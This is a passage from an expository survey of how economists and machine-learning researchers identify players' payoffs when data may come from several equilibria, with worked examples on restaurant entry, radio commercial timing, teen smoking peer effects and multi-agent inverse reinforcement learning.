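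Aguirregabiria and Mira show that the groups can be matched correctly if the hidden characteristic adds the same amount to the payoff whatever the covariates and the other players' actions. Fan, Jiang and Shi (2024), in *Estimation and inference in games of incomplete information with unobserved heterogeneity*, have since turned this approach into procedures for estimating payoffs and measuring the uncertainty of the estimates.

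The approach still assumes that everything the researcher doesn't see is either known to all players or private to one of them, and that the private shocks are independent and have a known distribution. If two of five firms shared information that the other three lacked, their decisions would be correlated within every group, and the researcher could mistake the correlation for additional groups. De Paula and Tang's comparison of neighboring games avoids this problem, but it detects whether there are several equilibria without estimating the payoffs.

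## How several equilibria in the data can reveal payoffs

Pooling markets that are in different equilibria biases the two-step estimator, but comparing them provides evidence about payoffs that a single equilibrium cannot. Across these markets, players with the same payoffs face rivals who behave differently, and their responses show how much rivals' actions affect their payoffs.

### A second equilibrium as a second equation

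Take the two restaurants again, and let a be a restaurant's average payoff from opening alone and b the interaction effect. With logistic shocks, a restaurant's log odds of opening are a + bp, where p is the probability that the other opens. If every street is in the lowest equilibrium, each restaurant opens 4.73% of the time, and the researcher learns only that

a + 0.0473b = −3.004.

The true values, a = −3.5 and b = 10.5, satisfy this equation. So do a = −3.004 and b = 0, which would mean that neither restaurant affects the other's payoff. The equation also holds for a = −2.5 and b = −10.7, which would mean that each loses from the other's presence. Data from more streets would not help, because p is the same on all of them. A covariate that affects both restaurants, such as local income, would not help either, because a would change along with p.

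Now suppose the researcher also sees streets in the highest equilibrium. Restaurants there open 99.9% of the time, with log odds of 6.990, so

a + 0.999b = 6.990.

Subtracting the two equations gives 0.952b = 9.994, so b is 10.5 and a is −3.5. The difference in equilibrium changes the rival's behavior without changing a firm's own payoffs, as the university towns did.

Sweeting (2008), in *The Strategic Timing Incentives of Commercial Radio Stations*, proves this for identical players with any number of actions T, when the shocks are independent and their distribution is known. The unknowns are T − 1 average payoffs and one interaction effect. A single symmetric equilibrium gives T − 1 equations and leaves the interaction effect unrestricted. A second equilibrium gives at least one more equation, which is enough to identify all T unknowns.

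### Why the correlation has the sign of the interaction effect

Usually the researcher can't see which equilibrium a market is in. *Inference of Signs of Interaction Effects in Simultaneous Games With Incomplete Information* (De Paula and Tang, 2012) shows that the correlation between players' actions can still reveal whether they gain or lose from one another's actions. The result does not require a particular form for the payoffs, the distribution of the shocks or the selection rule.

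In the independence test, the covariance of two firms' decisions came entirely from the difference between equilibria H and L, and it had the same sign as (p₁ᴴ − p₁ᴸ)(p₂ᴴ − p₂ᴸ). Suppose firm 2 enters more often in H. Firm 1's payoffs are the same in both equilibria, and only its expectation of what firm 2 will do differs. Firm 1 therefore enters more often in H if it gains from firm 2's presence, which makes the covariance positive, and less often if it loses, which makes the covariance negative.

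The argument extends to more players and more equilibria. In each equilibrium, player i acts with probability

pᵢ = F(aᵢ + δᵢ × the expected number of others who act),

where F is an increasing function and δᵢ is the interaction effect. Solving for the expected number of others gives an increasing function of pᵢ if δᵢ is positive and a decreasing one if δᵢ is negative. The covariance between player i's action and the number of others who act is therefore the covariance, across equilibria, between pᵢ and a function of pᵢ. Any quantity that varies has a positive covariance with an increasing function of itself and a negative one with a decreasing function.

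In the entry example with private shocks, there is only one equilibrium when competition lowers each firm's payoff by 0.5, so the correlation is zero and the researcher learns nothing about the sign of the interaction effect. If competition lowered each firm's payoff by 3 instead, there would be an equilibrium in which firm 1 enters whenever u₁ is above 0, which is half the time, and firm 2 never enters because it would expect to lose 1.5 to competition, more than the highest possible u₂. There would also be an equilibrium with the firms' roles reversed. If each equilibrium occurs in half of the regions, each firm enters 25% of markets. The two firms never enter together, whereas independent firms would do so in 6.25% of markets. The covariance is therefore −0.0625, so the interaction effect is negative.

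A researcher who knows which region is in which equilibrium also learns something about the size of the effect. Firm 1 never enters when its rival enters half the time, so half the cost of competition, d, must be at least 1, which means d is at least 2. The game has a third equilibrium, in which each firm enters 20% of the time. Observing this equilibrium as well would identify d as exactly 3, because a firm that enters 20% of the time has a threshold of 0.6, which must equal 0.2d.

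Sometimes there is no correlation to learn from. If the discount shop and the department store had private shocks, they could not have two equilibria. The discount shop would have to enter more often in the equilibrium where the department store does, but the department store would have to enter less often there. In larger games, some players may act equally often in every equilibrium. In a three-player example by de Paula and Tang, each player loses 1 for every other player who acts. Player 1 acts 6% of the time in both equilibria, while players 2 and 3 act 78% and 1% of the time in one equilibrium and 1% and 78% in the other. In simulations with 1,000 games, their test detected the negative sign for players 2 and 3 every time. For player 1, it was correctly inconclusive about 89% of the time.

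A covariate that affects only the rival can replace multiple equilibria in this argument, but it may produce a much weaker correlation. If half of the towns in the entry example with private shocks have a university, which raises only firm 1's payoff, the covariance is −0.0007. The researcher would need more than 400,000 markets for this covariance to be two standard errors from zero.

### When radio stations play commercials

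Sweeting used multiple equilibria to find out whether radio stations want to play their commercials at the same time. Advertisers would like them to, because listeners who change stations are then more likely to hear another commercial. But stations' revenue depends on ratings that measure their average audience, not the audience of their commercials.

Suppose two stations each have 100 regular listeners and play commercials half the time. During a station's commercials, half of its listeners switch to the other station if it is playing music. If both stations are playing commercials, only 20% of each station's listeners leave, for a CD or public radio. When the stations play commercials at different times, each commercial reaches 50 listeners, but each station's average audience is 100, because it gains during the other's commercials what it loses during its own. When they play commercials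 at the same time, each commercial reaches 80 listeners and the average audience falls to 90. Stations paid only for average audience would avoid each other's breaks. Sweeting's *Coordination, Differentiation and the Timing of Radio Commercials* shows that other assumptions about listeners give the opposite result, so only data can show which result holds.

The data are minute-by-minute logs of 1,091 music stations in 144 US markets, covering up to 59 weekdays per station in 2001. Sweeting studied whether stations played commercials at 50 minutes past the hour, 55 minutes past, or neither, in two afternoon drive-time hours and two other hours. A station's payoff from a time slot depends on the slot, the share of other stations in the market that choose it, and a private shock. The shock is plausibly private because DJs have to fit commercials around songs and news as they go.

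Stations across the country tend to play commercials at the same minutes, but this is not evidence that they want to coordinate, because some minutes suit every station. The ratings company counted listeners by quarter-hour, and a person had to listen for only five minutes to count in one. Someone who listened for ten minutes across a boundary could count in two quarter-hours, so stations avoided playing commercials around the boundaries.

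If the same minutes are suitable everywhere, however, commercials should peak at the same times everywhere. On October 30, 2001, between 5 and 6 pm, commercials in Orlando and in Rochester, New York, had three peaks each, but at noticeably different minutes. Coordination would produce this kind of clustering, at different times in different markets, if markets had settled on different equilibria. Stations that wanted to avoid one another would produce excess dispersion, meaning that the stations in each market would be spread more evenly over the time slots than if they chose independently.

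Clustering produces more lopsided markets than independent choices would. Suppose eight stations each choose between :50 and :55. If every station chooses :55 half the time, at least seven of the eight choose the same slot in 7.0% of markets. If stations choose :55 with probability 0.6 in half of the markets and 0.4 in the other half, the share rises to 11.5%, although :55 is equally popular overall. Sweeting found that independent choices fit the data from noon to 1 pm almost perfectly, but that between 5 and 6 pm there were too many lopsided markets, especially among smaller markets.

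De Paula and Tang later tested the same data in a different way. They used only the three largest stations in each market and did not assume that these stations had the same payoffs as one another or behaved alike. The two studies agree:

| Hour | Sweeting's estimated gain from matching all others | Significant clustering at :50 or :55 | De Paula and Tang reject a single equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
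| 12–1 pm | 1.8 | no | no |
| 4–5 pm | 3.3 | yes | yes |
| 5–6 pm | 3.4 | yes | yes |
| 9–10 pm | 0.5 | no | no |

When de Paula and Tang reject a single equilibrium, the correlations are positive for all three stations, so the stations want to coordinate. When they split the markets by size, they find this evidence only in the smallest third, during the two drive-time hours. In Sweeting's estimates for 4 to 5 pm, the average gain from coordinating is close to zero in the 49 largest markets, about 1.3 in the next 50 and about 2.9 in the rest.

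These gains are measured relative to the scale of the shocks. Suppose 60% of stations play commercials at one of the two times, which is about the drive-time average. With a gain of 3.3, a station that plays commercials at one of them would choose :55 with probability 0.12 if all the others chose :50, and with probability 0.88 if they all chose :55. Yet two clustering equilibria exist only if the gain is above 3.33. With smaller gains, each station responds to a shift by the others with a smaller shift of its own, and the market returns to an even split. At 3.5, stations choose :55 with probability 0.685 in one equilibrium and 0.315 in the other. (A third equilibrium, the even split, is unstable, and Sweeting leaves it out.)

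The 4 to 5 pm estimate is near this threshold, and markets differ in how many stations play commercials late in the hour. In simulations, 34% of markets had two equilibria at that time and none did at noon. Sweeting estimated that stations choose each equilibrium about equally often when both exist. The published version, *The Strategic Timing of Radio Commercials* (Sweeting, 2009), describes the resulting coordination as "far from perfect".

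### Do the premises hold?

Because correlated shocks could also explain correlated actions, Sweeting checked whether stations in the same market varied their choices together from day to day. Only about 5% of pairs had significantly correlated choices, about what chance would produce. This suggests that stations do not see each other's shocks and that markets do not switch equilibria during the year. De Paula and Tang also compared the largest station's choice on one day with the second-largest station's choice on the previous day and the third-largest's on the day before that. They still rejected the hypothesis of a single equilibrium in both drive-time hours.

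Permanent differences in payoffs between markets remain a problem. Suppose a researcher treats two groups of markets as two equilibria of the same game, but the players in one group earn more on average from acting. The estimated interaction effect is then

true interaction effect + (difference in average payoffs) / (difference in how often the rival acts).

The estimated effect of a rival's entry can even have the wrong sign. In the entry example with private shocks, suppose both firms earn 0.5 more on average in half of the markets. They then enter 60% of those markets and 40% of the others, so their decisions are positively correlated in the pooled data. A researcher who attributed this correlation to multiple equilibria would estimate the effect as −0.5 + 0.5/0.2 = 2 and conclude that each firm gains 2 from its rival's presence, when it loses 0.5.

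The same error arises if equilibrium selection is related to payoffs. De Paula and Tang allow selection to depend on anything that all the players and the researcher see, but not on private shocks. Suppose the busy streets also have residents who like eating out, so restaurants there earn 1 more on average. The estimated interaction effect is then about 11.6 instead of 10.5. The error is small because restaurants behave very differently in the two equilibria, which makes the denominator large.

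Local circumstances might make :55 better in some radio markets and :50 better in others. Sweeting allowed for such differences by assuming that they follow a normal distribution. During drive time, the estimated differences were practically zero and the gain from coordinating remained. He acknowledges that this may partly reflect the restrictive assumption about their distribution. In the other two hours, the model could hardly distinguish local differences from coordination, and the standard error of the gain from coordinating rose from about 0.4 to between 7 and 10.

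Sweeting finds it more convincing that coordination is strongest where theory predicts, during drive time and in small markets. In a 1994 survey, 70% of in-car listeners changed stations at least once during a commercial break, compared with 41% of listeners at home, so stations gain more from coordinating when people are driving. In small markets, listeners have fewer other stations to switch to. Any explanation based on local circumstances would have to account for both patterns. Traffic reports at fixed minutes might explain the drive-time pattern, but they don't obviously explain the small-market one. Sweeting still advises against relying on multiple equilibria alone when other evidence is available, because whether they exist may depend on how the researcher specifies the model. His data offered little other evidence, since a station's music format and owner hardly affected its timing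 during drive time.

### How many players are enough

Identifying the sign requires only two players, because the researcher does not have to work out which equilibria are in the data, but identifying the size requires more. With N identical players, the data give the probabilities that 0, 1, …, N of them act, and N of these probabilities are independent. If there are E equilibria, the unknowns are E choice probabilities and E − 1 selection probabilities, so N must be at least 2E − 1. Two equilibria again require three players.

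Suppose two identical restaurants are each open on half of all streets, and both are open on 26%. These data could come from opening rates of 60% on half of the streets and 40% on the other half, which would imply an interaction effect of about 4.1. They could also come from opening rates of 52.5% on 94% of streets and 10% on the rest, which would imply an effect of about 5.4. A third restaurant would help distinguish these cases because all three would be open on 14.0% of streets in the first and 13.6% in the second. But this difference would reach two standard errors only with more than 30,000 streets.

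According to de Paula and Tang, if N players differ from one another and the data contain more than (2ᴺ − 2)/N equilibria, the payoffs are not identified without further assumptions. For two players this limit is 1. Sweeting could avoid the problem by estimating each station's choice probabilities from its own record, although that record covers only 59 days and many stations in small markets were missing from the data.

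### Which equilibrium is better

The sign and size of the interaction effect do not show which equilibrium the players would prefer, because choices reveal nothing about payoffs that a player receives regardless of its own action.

In the restaurant example, if a closed restaurant earns 0, each restaurant earns about 7.0 on average on the busy streets and 0.05 on the quiet ones. Suppose an open restaurant also costs its neighbor 20 through noise and litter, whether or not the neighbor is open. Both restaurants would behave as before in every equilibrium, so the estimated interaction effect would still be 10.5, but each restaurant's average earnings would fall to about −13.0 on busy streets and −0.9 on quiet ones.

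Sweeting calculated that stations with a gain of 3.5 from matching would maximize their joint payoffs by choosing the same slot about 98% of the time, compared with 68.5% in equilibrium. This assumes that a station's timing affects other stations only through the gain from matching. If commercials at :55 also reduced every other station's audience, whatever those stations were playing, the stations in a market that clusters at :55 would do better to cluster at :50, but a researcher could not infer this from their choices. The calculation also leaves out the effect on listeners, who have fewer ways to avoid commercials when stations coordinate.

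## Peer effects and groups that settle differently

A radio market has about eight stations, but a school has hundreds of students. Economists who study groups as large as a school usually assume that each person responds to the group's average behavior and is too small a part of the group to change it. De Paula notes that some of these models coincide with games of incomplete information, but that the large number of players allows other ways of estimating them. The researcher can, for instance, measure each group's average separately. In a school of 400 students where 20% smoke, the standard error of that share is 2 percentage points. Schools can therefore be in different equilibria without biasing the measured averages, but the researcher still has to explain why the averages differ.

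### The reflection problem

Students in the same school tend to behave alike. They may respond to one another's behavior, they may respond to one another's backgrounds, or they may have similar backgrounds and live in similar conditions. In 1993, Charles Manski showed that in a linear model a researcher cannot separate the first two explanations, even if the third plays no role.

Suppose student i smokes yᵢ cigarettes a day, and

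yᵢ = a + bxᵢ + cX + JY + εᵢ.

Here xᵢ is the number of smokers in the student's family, X is the school's average of x, Y is the school's average of y, and εᵢ is a shock that averages zero in each school. The coefficient c measures the influence of schoolmates' family backgrounds, and J measures the influence of their smoking. Averaging the equation over the school gives Y = a + (b + c)X + JY, so if J is below 1,

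Y = (a + (b + c)X) / (1 − J).

Average smoking is an exact linear function of average family background, so it contains no separate information. Substituting it into the first equation gives

yᵢ = a/(1 − J) + bxᵢ + ((c + Jb)/(1 − J))X + εᵢ.

The data identify b and the whole coefficient on X, but not c and J separately. If b and the coefficient on X are both 1, then J could be 0.5 and c zero, or J could be zero and c could be 1. The difference matters to a school that persuades half of its students to smoke one fewer cigarette a day. This lowers the average by 0.5 directly. If J is zero, the average falls no further, but if J is 0.5, students also respond to one another and the average eventually falls by 1. Manski called this the reflection problem, after an observer who sees a person and a mirror image move together and cannot tell which causes the other to move.

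### A model with three possible averages

William Brock and Steven Durlauf published a model in 2001 in which people make a yes-or-no choice. Let y be 1 for a student who smokes and −1 for one who doesn't, and let m be the school's average of y, so that m is −1 if nobody smokes and 1 if everybody does. A student's payoff is

hy + Jym + a private shock,

where h is the student's own inclination to smoke and J is the strength of social influence. The middle term is positive for students who do what most others do. With logistic shocks, the log odds of smoking are 2(h + Jm). If all students have the same h, the average choice is tanh(h + Jm), where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. Students' expectations about the average are correct if

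m = tanh(h + Jm).

This equation has only one solution if J is at most 1. If J is above 1, it has three solutions when h is close enough to zero. For J = 1.5, h must be between about −0.21 and 0.21.

Take J = 1.5 and h = −0.1. The table shows how many students smoke for different expectations:

| Expected share of smokers | m | h + Jm | Share who then smoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3% | −0.894 | −1.441 | 5.3% |
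| 30% | −0.4 | −0.7 | 19.8% |
| 60.3% | 0.206 | 0.209 | 60.3% |
| 75% | 0.5 | 0.65 | 78.6% |
| 90.1% | 0.801 | 1.102 | 90.1% |

The equilibrium smoking rates are 5.3%, 60.3% and 90.1%. The middle one is unstable. If students expect a rate somewhat below 60.3%, even fewer smoke than they expected, and the rate falls to 5.3%. If they expect a rate somewhat above 60.3%, it rises to 90.1%. Without social influence, 45% would smoke.

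### How the curve separates the two influences

In this model m has to stay between −1 and 1, so it cannot be a linear function of average family background. This lets a researcher distinguish the influence of schoolmates' smoking from the influence of their backgrounds. Suppose J is 0.5, and compare three schools where family background makes h equal to 0, 1 and 2. Their averages m are 0, 0.895 and 0.986. Schoolmates' smoking therefore adds about 0.45 to the payoff term h + Jm between the first school and the second, but only 0.05 between the second and the third. An influence of schoolmates' backgrounds would add the same amount at each step.

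This argument relies on knowing that the influence of backgrounds is linear. If that influence could have any shape, it could flatten out in the same way. Schools with the same backgrounds but different equilibria give more direct evidence, as the quiet and busy streets did for the restaurants, if the schools have no hidden differences.

### Hidden differences between groups

Suppose students do not influence one another, and two schools with the same covariates have 20% and 30% smokers because a shop near the second school sells cigarettes to teenagers. The researcher doesn't know about the shop and assumes that h is the same in both schools. The log odds of smoking are −1.386 and −0.847, and m is −0.6 and −0.4. Under that assumption, the difference in log odds, 0.539, equals 2J × 0.2, so the researcher estimates J as 1.35.

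This estimate implies multiple equilibria, as would an estimate from any other pair of different shares, because two averages can fit the same h only if J is above 1. The shop therefore makes it look as if there are both peer influence and multiple equilibria. The estimates also imply a third equilibrium, in which 93% of students smoke, although no school comes close to that share.

In a 2007 paper, Brock and Durlauf proposed restrictions on such group-level shocks. One is that a group's shock stays the same over time. A group's move from one equilibrium to another then reveals J, just as comparing the two kinds of street revealed the restaurants' interaction effect. The restriction fails if the shop opened between the two observations of the group.

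They also consider restrictions for data from a single period. Suppose that schools where the observed covariates favor smoking tend, if anything, to have shocks that favor it too. With a single equilibrium, these schools would have more smokers on average. If they have fewer, some schools must have settled on different equilibria.

Another restriction is that the shocks of schools with the same covariates have a single-peaked distribution. Without peer influence, these schools' log odds of smoking would then have a single peak too, so two clusters would be evidence of influence. They would not prove that there are several equilibria, because influence just below the threshold for multiple equilibria can also push schools apart. The restriction would be a poor one if half of the schools were in tobacco-growing areas, because the shocks could then have two peaks.

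### Smoking in American high schools

*The Empirical Content of Models with Multiple Equilibria* (Bisin, Moro and Topa, 2011) applies the Brock–Durlauf model to teenage smoking. The data come from Add Health, a survey of a representative sample of American students in grades 7 to 12 in 1994–95, which asked students to name their friends. The paper uses the 45 high schools with at least 400 students.

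They compare two estimators. The direct estimator imposes equilibrium. For each candidate set of payoffs, it computes all the equilibria of every school and takes the one that makes that school's data most probable. It then chooses the payoffs with the highest likelihood. The other estimator is a version of the two-step method that uses each school's observed smoking rate as the rate its students expect. Both estimators allow the equilibrium to differ from school to school, and neither needs a selection rule.

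In simulations with one group of 20,000 students, the two estimators were about equally accurate, but the direct one took more than two and a half hours and the two-step one about half a minute. Bisin and colleagues also tested a third approach, which estimates a selection rule along with the payoffs, on 300 simulated schools of 200 students. When the rule had the right form, this approach's typical error in J was 0.025, compared with 0.080 for the two-step method. When the researcher wrongly assumed that no school was in the middle equilibrium, its error rose to 0.75, while the two-step method's error did not change.

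In the real data, separate estimates for each school show a positive and statistically significant effect of friends' smoking in every school. The search for multiple equilibria used a simpler version with only school-wide influence, in which J and the effects of age and grades vary between schools. The estimates of J range from 0.14 to 7.8. Of the 41 schools with reported equilibria, 40 have more than one, and 35 of those 40 are in the middle one.

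On average, 19% of students in the 41 schools smoke. If every school were in its lowest equilibrium, the share would be about 15 percentage points lower, so at these estimates the selection of equilibria accounts for about three quarters of all smoking. The abstract describes the drop as 15 percent of smoking, but the tables show percentage points. The abstract also reports that student interactions reduce smoking by about 70 percent, which is also in percentage points. If J were zero in every school, about 90% of students would smoke.

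### Why peer influence seems to prevent smoking

The second result follows from the term Jym. Since most students don't smoke, m is negative, and a positive J pulls students away from smoking. Setting J to zero removes this pull. One of the schools has 18.7% smokers and an estimated J of 6.5. If we ignore the differences between its students, the model fits these figures only if h is about 3.4, which means that almost all of them would smoke without peer influence. The estimates thus imply that not smoking is a custom most students would abandon if they didn't care what others did.

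But the same behavior has another description. Written in terms of the share of smokers p, the log odds of smoking in this school are approximately

−6.3 + 26p.

On this reading, a student's own inclination is −6.3, and schoolmates affect smoking only by encouraging it. Without their influence, about 0.2% of students would smoke. The two descriptions predict the same choices at every p. They differ in whether nonsmoking schoolmates discourage smoking or just don't encourage it. The researcher can't tell which is right because every student has schoolmates. Students taught at home might provide evidence, but they may also differ from schoolchildren in other ways.

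The size of the effect also depends on how the model treats differences between schools. Bisin and colleagues assume that the constant part of h is the same in all schools. In every school, fewer than half of the students smoke, so hidden reasons not to smoke in a particular school look the same as a larger J there. In the example with the shop, the researcher who estimated J as 1.35 would conclude that about 56% of students in both schools would smoke without peer influence, when the true shares are 20% and 30%.

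There are other reasons to doubt the estimates. In the school with 18.7% smokers, the middle equilibrium is very unstable, since a one-point rise in the expected percentage of smokers would raise the actual percentage by about four points. When Bisin and colleagues simulated this school over time, with friends' influence included, smoking almost disappeared if it started below about 17%, and otherwise spread to everyone. It is hard to see why 35 schools would stay in such an equilibrium. The estimates also imply that small changes in J can have very large effects. In another school, where 5.9% smoke, lowering J by 3% would raise the share to 9.1%, and lowering it by 5% would raise it to 99.8%.

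Bisin and colleagues acknowledge that they do not address hidden factors that students share, and that some of the measured school-wide influence may reflect differences between neighborhoods. They also take friendships as given, leave out addiction, and say that their results should not be taken literally. In their simulations, however, the same change in social influence can raise smoking in one school and lower it in another, depending on which equilibrium each school is in.

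### Pairs of best friends

In a pair of friends, fewer outcomes are possible than in a larger group, and the researcher can compare each person with one known peer. *Peer Effects and Multiple Equilibria in the Risky Behavior of Friends* (Card and Giuliano, 2013) studies best friends in the Add Health survey who had little experience of sex or other risky behavior at the first interview, so they are less likely to have chosen each other because they already behaved alike. The model also allows for unobserved traits that friends share.

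Card and Giuliano found that a teenager is almost 5 percentage points more likely to start having sex within a year if their friend does too, compared with a base rate of 11%. They found similar effects for smoking. When the effects are positive, it can be an equilibrium for both friends to start and also for neither to start, as with the two restaurants. They estimated the effects with models that specify how a pair selects between these equilibria and with methods that leave selection open.

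The choice between these approaches should matter less in pairs than in schools. An effect of 5 percentage points means that the friend's decision determines what about 5% of teenagers do. A pair has two equilibria only if this is true of both friends, which happens in about 0.25% of pairs if the friends' shocks are independent, and in at most 5% however similar the shocks are. In the schools, students respond to the whole group, and small responses by many people add up.

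### Smoking as a habit

*Dynamic Social Interactions and Smoking Behavior* (Arduini, Bisin and colleagues, 2024) uses Add Health interviews with the same students in several years. In its model, students lose payoff when their smoking differs from their smoking the year before, their own current preference, or their peers' smoking, and each loss grows with the square of the difference. Students also look ahead, and know that their friends will change after high school. With these payoffs, the model has a single equilibrium, in which students' smoking is a linear function of past smoking and current preferences. Differences between schools in the model therefore never come from equilibrium selection.

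A student's peers are all students of the same gender in the same grade and school. Arduini and colleagues compare different cohorts within the same school to account for conditions that its students share. They assume that families choosing a school cannot fully anticipate who else will be in their child's year. They find strong evidence of addiction, forward-looking behavior and large social effects. A static model fits the same data substantially worse and gives a much smaller estimate of peer influence, so leaving out habits can distort that estimate even if there is only one equilibrium.

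The two smoking studies also differ on how peer influence affects average smoking. In the dynamic model, students want to be close to their peers' average, so heavy smokers cut down and light smokers smoke more. In a large school these changes cancel out, so stronger conformity brings students closer together without changing average smoking. Arduini and colleagues therefore measure how much of a change in a student's smoking comes through peers, rather than how much smoking peers cause or prevent. In the earlier model, which uses data from the same survey, peer influence accounts for a difference of 70 percentage points in average smoking.

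## Equilibrium assumptions inside machine-learning methods

Economists who estimate peer effects or market entry usually state how they think an equilibrium arises. The same question arises in multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning, where machine-learning researchers infer the rewards of several interacting agents. They usually want one reward function to train a program or predict behavior. Many rewards fit any observed play, so each method needs a way to choose among them. Most assume that the observed agents, called demonstrators, played a particular kind of equilibrium.

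### The least predictable equilibrium

Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2013), in *Computational Rationalization*, assume that players tend toward a correlated equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, players may coordinate through a shared signal, such as a traffic light, and nobody gains by ignoring it. Each payoff is a weighted sum of known features, such as a driver's travel time and fuel use, with unknown weights. The regret of a pattern of play is the most that any player could gain by a simple change, such as always taking a different route.

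Waugh and colleagues keep every prediction whose regret is no higher than that of the observed play for every choice of payoff weights. From these, they choose the one with the highest entropy, which spreads probability as evenly as possible over the outcomes. They prove that it has the smallest worst-case error of these predictions. The calculation also produces numbers that a researcher can interpret as payoff weights.

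The choice can be far from what the demonstrators did. Suppose a village in the first section's stag hunt always hunts stag, and the only feature is the payoff in the table, with an unknown weight. If all four outcomes were equally likely, neither hunter could gain by switching, because stag and hare both earn 1 on average against a partner who hunts stag half the time. This prediction passes the regret test for every weight. It also has the highest possible entropy, so the method selects it and predicts that the hunters choose different animals half the time.

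Waugh and colleagues recognize that their assumption does not favor any correlated equilibrium over another. They suggest also requiring each player's average payoff to match the data. In the example, both hunters earn 2 only when they hunt stag together, so this requirement recovers the observed behavior.

A simulated test with seven drivers, each choosing among four routes home, violated the method's assumption because the drivers played a correlated equilibrium with approximately the highest total payoff. With only 16 observations, the method was already close to its best performance and predicted better than every alternative. Counting how often each outcome occurred was less accurate until about 10,000 observations, after which it did better because the counts converge to the true behavior and the method does not.

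The researchers then changed the game and predicted the new behavior from the weights they had learned. They measured errors by log loss, where one additional unit means that the prediction gave a typical outcome half the probability:

| Change to the game | Maximum-entropy method | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| New highway | 3.09 | 4.18 |
| Additional driver | 3.48 | 4.06 |
| Gas shortage | 3.14 | 3.50 |
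| Road construction | 2.97 | 3.35 |

Perfect knowledge of the drivers' behavior would have given a loss of about 2.7, and treating all outcomes as equally likely about 6.8. The method thus gave typical outcomes a probability 17% to 42% lower than the best possible prediction did. The experiment has no comparison group of drivers who played the maximum-entropy equilibrium, so errors in the estimated weights may explain part of this gap.

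### Naming the equilibrium in advance

Lin, Adams and Beling take a different approach in *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Certain General-sum Stochastic Games*. They argue that the researcher must know the players' solution concept, meaning the kind of equilibrium or cooperation they have agreed on, because their actions do not reveal it. They develop methods for five concepts:

- In a cooperative strategy, the players maximize the sum of their payoffs, even if one of them could gain by deviating.
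- In a coordination equilibrium, every player gets the highest payoff that the game offers them.
- In an adversarial equilibrium, no player would be worse off if the others changed their actions.
- The last two concepts are the Nash equilibrium and the correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff, which is the economists' rule of highest joint profit.

Even when the solution concept is specified, many rewards are consistent with the observed play. For the cooperative, coordination and adversarial concepts, Lin and colleagues start from a prior guess at the rewards and choose the closest rewards for which the observed play satisfies the concept. If the prior guess is zero for every payoff, the estimated payoffs are all zero too.

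The stag hunt illustrates what happens if the researcher assumes the wrong equilibrium concept. Hunting stag together is a coordination equilibrium, while hunting hare together is an adversarial equilibrium because a hare hunter earns 1 whatever the partner does. Suppose a researcher studies a village that hunts hare, and the prior guess equals the true payoffs. If the researcher assumes an adversarial equilibrium, the guess already satisfies the conditions, and the method returns the correct payoffs.

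If the researcher assumes a coordination equilibrium, the payoff from hunting hare together must be at least as high as the payoff from hunting stag together. The prior guess is 1 for hare and 2 for stag. If the researcher is equally uncertain about each payoff, the closest payoffs that satisfy the condition are 1.5 for both. Since the prior guess was correct, the estimate is less accurate after using the data.

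### Taking turns with errors

In *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Yu, Song and Ermon define an equilibrium that is unique for given payoffs, so the question of selection does not arise. Players take turns reconsidering their actions indefinitely. Each responds to the others' current actions, with errors that follow the logistic formula used for Ann. The equilibrium is the long-run frequency of each combination of actions. It is unique because errors can eventually lead from any combination to any other.

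With a precision of 4, two hunters who take turns choosing in the first section's stag hunt would hunt stag together 49.1% of the time, hare together 49.1% of the time, and different animals 1.8% of the time. They would hunt one animal together for long stretches, then switch to the other. On this view, if a village has hunted only hare for generations, that is evidence that the payoffs favor hare.

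The model also gives the wrong payoffs for hunters who cannot see each other's choice in time to respond. Suppose each knows only that the other almost always hunts hare. With the same payoffs and precision, each hunts stag on about 2.1% of days, independently of the other. A researcher who assumes that they respond to each other's current action would see that a hunter is just as unlikely to hunt stag when the partner does, and would conclude that hare pays about 0.96 more than stag whatever the partner hunts. Stag actually pays 1 more than hare when the partner hunts stag.

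The survey *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that programs trained with Yu, Song and Ermon's method outperformed an imitation-learning benchmark on tasks including cooperative navigation, communication and a competitive game of keep-away. But a program can do well at a task without learning the demonstrators' rewards.

### Holding the other agents fixed

Another approach turns a game into several single-agent problems. For each player, the researcher treats the others' observed strategies as part of the environment and applies an ordinary method for inferring one agent's rewards. According to Freihaut and Ramponi, Fu and colleagues did this in a 2021 paper but did not address the problem of multiple equilibria.

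Like the best-response inequalities, the approach needs no selection rule. But if the inferred reward depends only on the player's own action, it is an average over the others' actions in the equilibrium that produced the data. In the hare village, where hunters hunt stag 2.1% of the time, the average payoff from stag is 0.96 below that from hare. The same stag hunt has another equilibrium, the stag village, where hunters hunt stag 97.9% of the time and the average payoff from stag is 0.96 above that from hare. A researcher who treated the hare village's payoff difference as a fixed taste would predict that a hunter who moved to the stag village would still hunt stag only 2.1% of the time.

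Lin and colleagues use financial trading to show when the approach is reasonable. In a stock market with many traders, individual actions tend to cancel out, so each trader can treat the rest as random background. But in a cryptocurrency market dominated by a few traders, each has to anticipate how the others will respond.

Two of the experiments by Waugh and colleagues measure how much this simplification worsens prediction. One uses 2,205 records of six hotel chains opening or closing hotels in Texas. A single-agent method reduced the prediction error by 4.3% compared with counting outcomes, while their method reduced it by 6.3%. The two methods predicted equally well whether any chain would act, but theirs was better at predicting which one.

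The other experiment uses a laboratory entry game in which four students repeatedly decided whether to enter a market. The researchers' method outperformed a regression equivalent to a single-agent method when the only feature was the average payoff. When they added summaries of past rounds, the gap narrowed, and the regression was better in small samples. The students' recent experience seems to have contained much of the strategic information.

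### Does entropy make the equilibrium unique?

Since about 2019, much of the literature has used quantal response equilibrium instead. In this equilibrium, each player chooses an action with probability proportional to e^(precision × that action's average payoff), where the average is over the strategies the others play. Players behave this way if they maximize their average payoff plus 1/precision times the entropy of their own strategy, so machine-learning researchers call such games entropy-regularized.

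Freihaut and Ramponi write that this regularization guarantees a unique equilibrium and so removes the selection problem. That is true of zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. Take a penalty kick. The kicker gains v if the goalkeeper dives the wrong way and t from kicking left, which is the stronger side. The goalkeeper loses the same amounts. If the kicker goes left with probability p, the goalkeeper dives left with probability q, and the precision is 1, then

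ln(p/(1 − p)) = v(1 − 2q) + t and ln(q/(1 − q)) = v(2p − 1).

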